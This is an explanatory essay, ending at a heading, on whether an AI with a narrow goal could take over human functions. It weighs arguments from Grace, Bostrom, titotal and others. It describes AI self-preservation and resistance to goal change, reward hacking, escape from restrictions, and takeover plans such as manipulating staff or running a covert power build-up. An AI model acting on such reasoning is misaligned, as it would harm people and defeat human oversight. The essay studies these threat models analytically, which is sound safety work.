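# Whether an AI system with a narrow goal could take over human functions, and how much harm it could do

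## What the argument says and what its terms mean

An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, mainly because a very capable system might pursue the wrong goal. A narrow goal is an objective that refers to few features of the world, such as a count of paperclips or a test score. Some critics argue that a system built around such a goal would be too fragile in other areas to take over what people and institutions do, which limits how bad a realistic AI catastrophe could get. Their opponents reply that a badly specified system with enough resources could do great harm even if it were incompetent at most things.

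### The case that the critics answer

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) summarized the usual case for existential risk from AI in three parts, then looked for weaknesses in it.

I. If people build superhuman AI systems (she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human), any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is useful and therefore profitable, and training may produce it even if nobody intends it.

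II. Such systems will probably aim at outcomes that are about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody has a reliable way to give a system human goals, or any other specific goal.

III. Systems with bad goals, in the numbers likely to occur, could take control of the future from humans. They might do so quickly, through new technology or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources.

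The reply from fragility can grant the first two parts for the sake of argument. Its target is part III. Grace has objections of her own to that part, and most of them are of a different sort. She argues, for instance, that human power comes from accumulated knowledge and coordination far more than from any individual's intellect: the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not cut it to an afternoon. That objection would apply even to a machine with no gaps in its competence. The reply from fragility depends on the gaps. (Grace's own verdict on the whole case is that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.)

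Both sides argue over the same example, the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than the ablest people at nearly everything the mind does, including science, wisdom and dealing with other people. He explicitly excludes Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because it was good at only one thing. The machine in the story therefore has a very narrow goal but very broad ability. In the story, Bostrom assumes this breadth of ability, which the critics doubt.

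Some intermediate aims would help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same ones. Bostrom (2012) named this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* and listed five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips would be likely to pursue them.

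The underlying idea goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, as Bostrom acknowledges. It applies even to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, which could go on acquiring resources forever to recheck its count, provided the checking sacrifices nothing it cares about. But Bostrom says expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily or that faces rivals of similar power. Grace argues that taking over the world would help a little with almost any project, including her own search for romance, but would take so much effort that the idea is laughable for nearly every human goal. Whether an AI system would find it worthwhile depends on how much effort it would take and how much it would help, so showing that the incentive exists is not enough. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out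 that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing philosophical accounts are adequate.

### The weak-points argument

In numbered steps, the reply from fragility, or weak-points argument, runs like this:

- P1. Developers test and correct a system optimised for a narrow goal only in the situations that the goal makes common.
- P2. The system therefore has weak points elsewhere.
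- P3. Taking over human functions needs adequate performance in many domains, over long plans, against resistance and with material support.
- P4. One serious failure is enough to stop the attempt.
- C1. So the system cannot take over.
- P5. The largest catastrophes require a takeover.
- C2. So a realistic AI catastrophe is limited in size.

P1 and P2 describe a kind of selection. Testing exposes mistakes that lower the system's score on its target, and people fix them, but other mistakes survive because nobody has a reason to look for them. The pseudonymous writer titotal, who has also argued that the first human-level systems will be full of bugs, gives a human parallel in *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, which did not hurt his chess. titotal concludes that a system should likewise be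 especially unreliable at things it was never meant to do, "like conquer the entire planet".

P3 concerns the abilities a system would need to take over human functions. A reader who replied to the essay named some of these abilities: strategic planning, getting people to further the system's goal, and controlling physical systems. The reader argued that developers may well train systems in exactly these abilities. Such training would make the relevant situations common, so the argument challenges P1 more than P3.

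P4 links P2 and P3 to C1 by assuming that a takeover succeeds only if every step does. If a system could fail at a step, recover and try again without anyone stopping it, its weak points would only slow it down, and C1 would not follow.

### The opposing argument

The other side starts from the objective and asks much less of the system's abilities.

- O1. Any objective that people give a system leaves out some of what people value.
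- O2. A capable optimiser sacrifices what its objective leaves out whenever the sacrifice raises its score.
- O3. With enough resources under the system's control, the loss is large, even if the system is incompetent elsewhere.
- C3. So one badly specified system can do great harm without being competent at everything.

O1 concerns the proxy objective, the measurable target that a system is given in place of what its designers actually want. A simple example shows how O2 is supposed to work. Suppose a system divides a fixed budget between producing paperclips, which its objective counts, and keeping a river clean, which its objective omits. Any money spent on the river leaves less for paperclips, so the system scores highest by spending nothing on the river. This is true however much people care about the river, because the objective doesn't count their concern. The system needs no hostility,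 and no skill beyond moving money between accounts. The amount of damage depends on the size of the budget and on what else draws on it, which is the subject of O3.

A related but much stronger argument concludes that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out this argument in *Extinction Risks from AI* to examine what kind of formal model could test it, and they take no position on whether its conclusion is true. They call the conclusion Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The first premise is that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect. The second is that a misspecified goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment, since almost anything can be dismantled for resources. The third is that enough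 disruption kills people, because they depend on that environment. The fourth is that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail by default, because it could act through people or institutions, build tools or copies of itself, break the restrictions physically, or do something that nobody foresaw.

Any one of those four routes is enough, so a single hole in the restrictions defeats the people who set them, whereas in P4 a single failure defeats the system. Which picture fits better depends on how powerful the agent is. Kovarik and colleagues explicitly assume agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and in the version they analyse, extinction comes only in that limit. A defender of the weak-points argument can therefore accept their reasoning and deny that any such agent will exist. C3 is harder to dismiss in this way, because O1 to O3 need only a system that is good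 at raising its own score and has large resources.

### Four kinds of weak point

A weak point is anything that can make a system fail. The word covers four rather different things.

Stockfish, a chess program that can easily beat any human player, has a gap in competence. It misjudges certain positions in which it has more pieces but no way to turn them into a win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* works through examples and reports that people who have only just learnt the game can see the problem, while Leela Chess Zero, a rival program built on a neural network, does no better. The essay argues, against critics, that because Stockfish wins anyway, an AI system would not need to beat people at every task to take over.

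Some flaws do little damage until an opponent exploits them. Bostrom discusses a classic case from probability theory, an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance to rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance to no rain. It will consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookie who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whatever the weather. Bostrom notes that without the bookie, the incoherence may do the agent almost no harm.

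A third kind is a flaw in the objective. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of an AI agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that learned to score by going round in circles instead of racing. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way the designers did not want.

Finally, a system can depend on people for power, parts and repair. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* says of the present situation that "if our culture collapsed, so would our software stack." It then describes a hypothetical system without that dependence, which could staff and defend a whole robotic industry by itself.

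These weak points enter the two arguments at different places. If P1 and P2 are right, AI systems will have gaps in competence and exploitable flaws, because testing in familiar situations would miss them. Dependence on people does not come from narrow testing, since even a perfectly tested system would need electricity. The argument includes this dependence through the words "material support" in P3. A flawed objective is a weak point in ordinary engineering terms, but it is also O1, the starting point of the opposing argument. The circling boat is a failure to its designers, but it scores well, and the flaw need not slow it down. Anyone who lists reward hacking among the reasons why AI systems will stay harmless therefore has to explain why the flaw would disable a system and not merely point it in a bad direction.

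### Displacement, takeover and large harm

"Taking over human functions" is also ambiguous. It can mean displacement, in which AI does work or makes decisions that people used to handle, with or without their consent. A bank that replaces its loan officers with software has displaced them, but it can hire them back. The phrase can also mean takeover, in which AI gains control over people that they cannot reverse. Large harm is distinct from both and concerns how much people lose, whoever is in charge.

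Displacement, takeover and large harm can each occur without the others. Grace describes a world where AI systems do impressive intellectual work, many buyers use it, and the proceeds go to the systems' human owners. Displacement could go very far in that world without a takeover. A takeover could leave people in their jobs if directing their work served the system's goal. It need not even be harmful, since Bostrom hoped for a superintelligence with unrivalled power and philanthropic aims. Large harm requires neither displacement nor takeover. For example, software that schedules maintenance for a country's dams might have an objective that counts only electricity sold, and so put off repairs year after year until a dam burst above a city and killed thousands of people. The engineers could still switch the software off the same afternoon, so nobody would have permanently lost control.

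The dam example shows why the argument needs P5. C1 is the claim that there will be no takeover, and C2 is the claim that the largest catastrophes will not happen. C2 follows from C1 only if the largest catastrophes are connected to takeover, and only P5 connects them. "Takeover" must also have its strict sense throughout. If C1 meant only that AI will not displace people from most of their work, P5 could not link it to C2.

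The gap is easier to see in terms of probability. Write L for a catastrophe of the largest size and T for a takeover. Then

Pr(L) = Pr(T) × Pr(L given T) + Pr(no T) × Pr(L given no T).

P1 to P4 concern Pr(T). P5 is the claim that Pr(L given no T) is zero or close to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover always brings the largest catastrophe, and that the chance of that catastrophe without a takeover is 2 per cent. If weak points cut the chance of a takeover from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the total risk falls from 11.8 per cent to about 3 per cent. About two thirds of the remaining risk comes from catastrophe without a takeover, which P1 to P4 do nothing to reduce.

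The critics' assumption P5 has a parallel in the basic case in Grace's outline, where the bad future also comes about through AI systems taking control, and rapidly destroying humanity is one way they could do so. The opposing argument does not depend on takeover, so C1 and C3 are compatible. A system may be unable to take over and still do great harm. The two arguments conflict only at C2, and only once someone specifies how large "great" is and where the limit lies. Even if P5 is granted, C2 rules out only the catastrophes that need a takeover. It leaves open whether the worst of the rest would kill ten thousand people or a billion.

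## Narrow goals and narrow abilities

If P1 of the weak-points argument is right about how developers test AI systems, a system with a narrow goal will also have narrow abilities. The main reason to doubt this is a thesis about how goals and intelligence are related.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in the same 2012 paper as instrumental convergence. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which can serve any goal. Someone looking for a cheap and reliable supplier of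 steel searches in the same way whether the steel will become paperclips or hospital beds.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself may not stay intelligent for long. He also holds that an agent can be intelligent without being rational in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

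Grace describes a series of devices that become more capable while their goal stays the same, though she uses the example for another purpose. All of them keep a room at 68 degrees. The simplest is a thermostat, a more capable one also controls the windows, and the most capable upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire.

The examples that people usually argue about differ in the same way:

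| System | What its goal refers to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature | Switch the heating on and off |
| Chess engine | The result of a game | Play chess better than any person |
| Language-model agent told to maximise one score | One number | Write, program, look things up and operate other software |
| Imagined paperclip superintelligence | The number of paperclips | Nearly everything the human mind does, and better |

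All four goals are narrow, but only the thermostat and the chess engine have narrow abilities. P1 describes those two well, because their developers built and tested them for one task. The language-model agent gets most of its abilities before it gets its goal. Developers train the underlying model on text about nearly everything and correct its mistakes on many kinds of task before a user tells it to raise one number, so the goal can't narrow the training. A defender of P1 might answer, probably correctly, that nobody has tested the agent at running a port in wartime, but the narrow goal is not the reason for that.

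*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a bare possibility and then use it as if it made hostile AI likely. The criticism seems fair, and Bostrom himself says only that a narrow goal and broad abilities can logically be combined. That is enough to show that a narrow goal doesn't guarantee narrow abilities, but it doesn't establish how often the systems that companies build will have one without the other.

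*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence completely from values. It argues that evolved intelligence involves values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If the same held for machines, P1 would gain some support, because a system that needed only paperclips would learn only what is relevant to paperclips. But a language model learns to predict text of every kind, whatever people later ask it to do. Bostrom had also anticipated part of the objection. He expected even an alien to care about food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved, but he saw no reason to expect the same of an artificial mind.

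### Whether a capable system would keep a narrow goal

Some critics think the combination of a narrow goal and broad ability would be unstable, because a machine that clever would notice that its goal was foolish.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control, the word means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. In the claim that intelligence can go with any goal, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon conclude that using either sense throughout would make one of the premises false.

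Müller and Cannon argue that game-playing programs pose no existential risk, even though they already play far better than people, because a chess program processes nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or the possibility of harming its opponents. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to look beyond a task as a mark of general intelligence. They compare it to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide that the battle is not worth winning. They ask why a Go program that could work out that it can't win while switched off couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

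The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a standard to decide whether another goal was better, and its present goal is the only standard it has. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to, and would usually keep the one it had. The same reasoning applies to the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. The machine can consider this claim, but if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false whenever both choices lead to the same number of wins, and a more intelligent machine should be better at rejecting false claims.

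Häggström describes a case in which the goal would change. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless its captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return for obedience. The captive compares the two outcomes and rewrites its own goal. Cases like this led Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, to distinguish a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. Their examples count against the strong version, which says that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any environment, but not against the weak version, which says only that each pairing can exist in some environment.

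Häggström also admits a gap in his reply. The paperclip maximiser would give up its goal if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and he is sceptical too. He adds that even if they hold, people might not be safe, since the true morality could favour replacing them with something happier.

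The dispute does not support P1, whichever side is right. Müller and Cannon expect a broadly capable machine to revise its goal, so they assume the breadth that the weak-points argument denies. They also come close to the opposing argument at the end of their paper, where they say that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage "if designed or used badly".

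A related objection starts from the machine's understanding of its own flaws. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues against stories in which an AI system carries out a kindly instruction in a monstrous way. In one, a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical used in the brain's reward system. In another, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine that has learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

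Loosemore generalizes Hibbard's answer. He argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Yet in these stories, its engineers tell it that a design error has led it to a terrible plan, and it carries on anyway. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he thinks no intelligent system could hold that assumption while knowing its own fallibility. He expects such a machine to redesign itself so that each decision depends on a great many weak constraints from the whole context, as he believes decisions do in people.

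The usual reply is that a mistaken belief is different from an unwelcome goal. If a machine learns that the drip will not raise its measure of pleasure, it has a reason to drop the plan. But learning that its designers meant something else by "pleasure" gives it no motive to change unless its goal refers to what they meant. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that evolution favoured sex because it produces children, but they see no reason to adopt evolution's "purpose" as their own.

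Designers could try to make the goal refer to their intentions, for instance by having the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky worried that it might rewire the programmers' brains so that they said yes. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to check before acting would do the rewiring before it had checked. His question is reasonable if the instruction works as the programmers meant it to, but O1 gives reason to doubt that it would. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful. It proposes aiming for systems that follow instructions safely, where the most important motivations are those that make a system reject options for going rogue. It argues that this aim leaves more room for error than giving a machine ideal long-term values.

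### Systems that pursue a goal only some of the time

The paperclip maximiser is consistent as well as narrow, since it judges every option by the same standard and takes any opportunity that scores higher. Real systems may be much less thorough. Grace calls machines that push towards a goal without being consistent maximisers "pseudo-agents". In a sense every possible agent is one, because perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation, but Grace is interested in the weak ones. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might keep a house tidy for years without looking for strange new ways to do so, or for ways to make itself more consistent.

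Grace doubts that commercial pressure will lead developers to build fully consistent maximisers. Buyers want systems that can turn an objective into a plan, which favours systems that pursue goals to some degree. But if consistent maximisers tend to cause damage whenever someone specifies a goal slightly wrong, buyers will also pay to avoid them, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

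An inconsistent system also won't necessarily become more consistent by correcting itself. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are circular. Suppose it notices that it sometimes values oranges above pears and sometimes below, and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular.

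Pseudo-agents pose less risk of takeover, since a system that ignores most opportunities to gain power is less likely to gain it. How much less depends on how weak they are. Grace concedes that humans are pseudo-agents too, and that they already resemble maximisers closely enough to be alarming. People have built empires without a consistent set of preferences. O3 requires even less, since a system that controls a large budget can misspend it by reflex.

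titotal, who drew the comparison with Bobby Fischer, argues that training works against what he calls fanatical AI, a system that pursues one fixed goal by any means. Developers improve a system by trial and error, keeping the versions that do well and deleting those that cause trouble. Imagine that a system running a paint factory finds that injuring workers increases its output of red liquid. It gains a few litres, and then its owners shut it down. Killing everyone might give the highest score of all, but every smaller step in that direction ends in deletion, so trial and error is very unlikely to find the way there.

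Fanaticism also makes a system worse at ordinary work. If a shop asks for an attractive colour for its shopfront, a fanatical system spends a year looking for the perfect shade when it could have found an adequate one in days. The system also has to resist any upgrade that would change its goal, and it will probably be caught doing so.

As titotal says, this argument assumes that AI ability grows fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm and punishing it. Training that removes open violence can still reward harm that is small or well hidden, and titotal expects it to. He also describes larger exceptions, such as a dictator who rewards a military system for killing, or a chief executive who overlooks his system's crimes because they raise the share price. So the argument mainly gives reason to doubt that an AI system will openly attempt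 a takeover early on. It gives much less reason to doubt that a system will cause harms that nobody traces to it, or that somebody powerful profits from.

### Goals with limits

A narrow goal can be limited or unlimited. "Make as many paperclips as possible" and "make a thousand paperclips today" are both about paperclips, but only the first always leaves more to gain. Limits therefore look like an easy safety measure. Grace observes that someone who cares mainly about winning the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to spend the time gathering resources to play better chess.

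A limit on scale isn't enough on its own. Bostrom's agent whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips could go on recounting them forever. This is the over-verification problem, in which a system keeps acting to make sure that a finished task is finished. Suppose that success is worth 1 unit, that the chance of an unnoticed mistake starts at 1 per cent, and that each check cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The chance never reaches zero, so another check always adds a little expected value, and the system never stops unless checking carries a penalty. If each check subtracts a millionth of a unit, the system stops after four, because a fifth would add only nine ten-millionths.

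Endlessly checking whether the goal has been met is a danger only when the goal gives no weight to anything else. Even a very small competing use for its resources is enough to stop the system. People with several aims rarely keep rechecking a finished task for the same reason. A deadline also helps. If the goal is to deliver a bottle of milk within ten minutes, nothing the system does after that can affect whether it succeeded. "As soon as possible" is a worse instruction, because after the delivery the system could still spend a planet's resources on confirming that the bottle contained milk.

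A repeating goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, gives a system a reason to protect its future output. Seizing the world's resources to recount the paperclips might provoke people into closing the factory, which would endanger next year's output far more than a miscount would. Deadlines and limits on quantity reduce the incentive to take over, but they don't change what the system is able to do. They also don't prevent harm within those limits, so a delivery robot with a ten-minute deadline could still run someone over on the way.

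### Whether current models pursue one goal at all

All the systems above have goals because someone imagined them that way. Current language models may fail in a much messier fashion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from consistently aiming at the wrong thing and how much from inconsistency. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

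error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a bias of 4 and no variance. Another model answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, so its average is right and its variance is 16. Both have a mean squared error of 16. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

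They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, and generally ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. For the questions, they adapted the same decomposition to probabilities instead of numbers. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Because longer reasoning usually means a harder question, they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. This comparison controls for the question's difficulty, but confusion might still cause longer attempts, rather than the reverse.

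Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

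Hägele and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers at a time on the science questions. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. They note that averaging often won't work for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't repeat an irreversible action.

Hägele and colleagues conclude from all this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several critics think this conclusion goes too far. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong. By the same measure, a rock would count as perfectly coherent. He adds that the paper largely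 assumes that models don't deceive their developers on purpose. In the comments on his essay, someone writing as one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the text overstates the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

Two other essays on the forum LessWrong criticize the hot mess paper on different grounds. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments on reasoning length are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single measure of incoherence combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

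RobertM's point about the ratio matters most for the weak-points argument, because what a system can achieve depends on the amount of its error, not the share that comes from variance. If a larger model cuts bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, its error falls from 12 to 3 while its error-incoherence rises from 25 to 67 per cent, so it is less coherent by this measure but much more reliable. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed a rule that allows for this. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports his suggestion that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability doubles while that fraction falls by a quarter, effective capability still rises by half.

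The experiments give some support to the idea that current models are poor at pursuing any one aim through a long and difficult task, which would be a serious weakness in a takeover. They provide little evidence about O1. Hägele and colleagues explain that bias has two parts. A model may miss the target it was trained on, or the target itself may differ from what its designers intended. They believe their tasks contained no meaningful error of the second kind. They worry that this kind would come to dominate where the target is badly chosen, because greater ability shrinks the variance and the first kind of bias but leaves the wrong target in place.

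## Failures in unfamiliar situations

Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistency in familiar kinds of work, such as science questions and software repairs. P2 of the weak-points argument is about unfamiliar work, where developers had no reason to look for mistakes.

### Two thresholds

The fullest defence of this premise is *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, an essay by titotal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do the same range of intellectual tasks as a person. All complex software has bugs and all people and animals have mental flaws, so titotal thinks that anyone who expects AGI to have neither needs a very good reason. He gives the example of a system designed to make paperclips, whose flaws in geopolitical skill nobody would correct.

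One reader objected that the essay used "bug" for everything from a program that crashes when it divides by zero to a person's false beliefs, and titotal agreed that separating the kinds would make sense. He also accepted the reader's summary of his view, which was that both a system's good behaviour and its competence may fail to carry over to situations unlike those in its training. He hopes that the failures of competence will give people enough time to deal with the failures of good behaviour. That hope is reasonable only if competence carries over about as badly as good behaviour does.

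titotal doesn't claim that AGI could never be a threat. He distinguishes two thresholds of intelligence and freedom from bugs. A system past the lower one could escape its developers' control and attempt an attack on humanity. A system past the higher one could win. titotal thinks the higher threshold lies far above the lower, so he expects a great many systems to fall between them, and the first attacks to come from systems that can't succeed. A computer copy of Bobby Fischer's brain would count as human-level intelligence, but he doubts that it could take over the world.

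If P1 is right, a wide gap between the thresholds is plausible. The first steps of a takeover, such as talking an employee into granting access, resemble the conversation and writing that developers train models to do. Later steps, such as holding territory against an army, are unlike almost anything in training, so a system could keep getting better at starting a takeover while hardly improving at finishing one.

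### Whether a system could plan around its gaps

A system with gaps in its abilities might still succeed if it knew where they were. titotal pointed out that a system could read every manual on backflips and still fall over the first time someone put it in a robot body. A reader replied that the system would know this and choose a plan that needed no backflips, and that if it did need one, it could manipulate someone into training it to do one.

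titotal's answer was that a takeover can't avoid its own equivalents of the backflip. The most plausible plan, in his view, is a slow one. The system builds up wealth and power through a company or small country that believes it is in charge, then uses its laboratories to develop an overwhelming weapon. The plan has many steps and depends on a lot of unpredictable people. There are no training examples for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so at some point the system has to guess. Another reader thought that a patient system could put off the risky steps until it had improved enough to take them. Whether it can afford to wait depends on how soon a stronger rival appears.

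The system may also be wrong about itself. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal imagines a reasoner that follows the rules of probability but starts out almost 100 per cent certain that the earth is flat. He expects it to invent ever more elaborate conspiracies instead of correcting the mistake. Probability theory supports him only under certain conditions. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the earth is round ÷ probability of the evidence if it is flat).

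Suppose a reasoner believes the earth is flat and puts the odds that it is round at one to a trillion. Twelve independent observations, each ten times more likely if the earth is round, would bring those odds to even. The false belief survives if the reasoner began with exactly 100 per cent certainty, or if it has a conspiracy theory that predicts each observation about as well as a round earth does, so that the observations barely change the odds. Evidence can therefore correct an ordinary false belief, but a flaw can last if it also distorts how the system interprets the evidence against it.

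Some steps can't be calculated in advance either. For example, an exact simulation of N electrons on a grid with ten points for each coordinate needs 10<sup>3N</sup> numbers. Three water molecules contain 30 electrons and so need 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, which have errors. *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (Grilo, 2024), a collection of summaries of titotal's posts, reports that no known method can guarantee 1 per cent accuracy for the band gap of an arbitrary material, a property that helps to determine how well it conducts electricity. Missing information can also prevent calculation, and titotal argues that no amount of computing would let a system reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try. A plan with steps like these needs experiments, which take time, sometimes fail and may attract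 attention. But Grilo adds that a system may find an efficient shortcut where exact calculation is hopeless, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins.

Long-term strategy is probably the hardest of these skills to practise. Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, argues that the only way to evaluate it is to let a system make a decision and wait years for the outcome. An engineering design can be much quicker to check. Natural selection had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement, far longer than AI companies have. Seth Herd replied that people learn strategy largely from stories of other people's successes and failures, which a machine can read too. Lee partly agreed but said these stories are a biased sample, because people pass on the ones that are surprising or confirm their existing beliefs.

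Lee allows that a poor strategist could still do harm. A system that could engineer self-copying machines might be able to take over with only a chatbot's level of strategy. It might also build a successor with better judgement. P3 relies on the assumption that a takeover needs many abilities at an adequate level, but one extraordinary ability could make many of the others unnecessary.

### Weak points that an opponent looks for

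The clearest case of a very strong system with a hidden weakness comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program purely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

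The attacker's most effective trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo usually treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

This is close to what P1 and P2 predict. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and since neither side had a reason to aim for such rings, it got little practice with them. The result also counts against the reply that a capable system will detect its own gaps, because KataGo misjudged the positions in which it was about to lose.

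KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested that defence and two others, which were repeatedly retraining the program against newly trained attackers and replacing its neural network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring trick. This weakens the claim that developers will correct faults from one version to the next, at least where an opponent keeps looking for them.

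The conditions strongly favored the attackers, though, because they could play against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Developers have similar access to an AI system before they release it, so they could search it for weak points in the same way. People trying to stop a system that had already escaped might get only a few attempts, and the system could change its methods after each one.

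The Go result also suggests that a narrow AI system could be dangerous despite its gaps. The attacker was itself a narrow system that played Go badly overall, but it beat a much stronger opponent by finding one flaw. Banks, power companies and governments have flaws too, so an AI system with many gaps might defeat a strong institution in the same way. A low level of general competence is therefore not a reliable sign of safety.

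### Gaps that training closes

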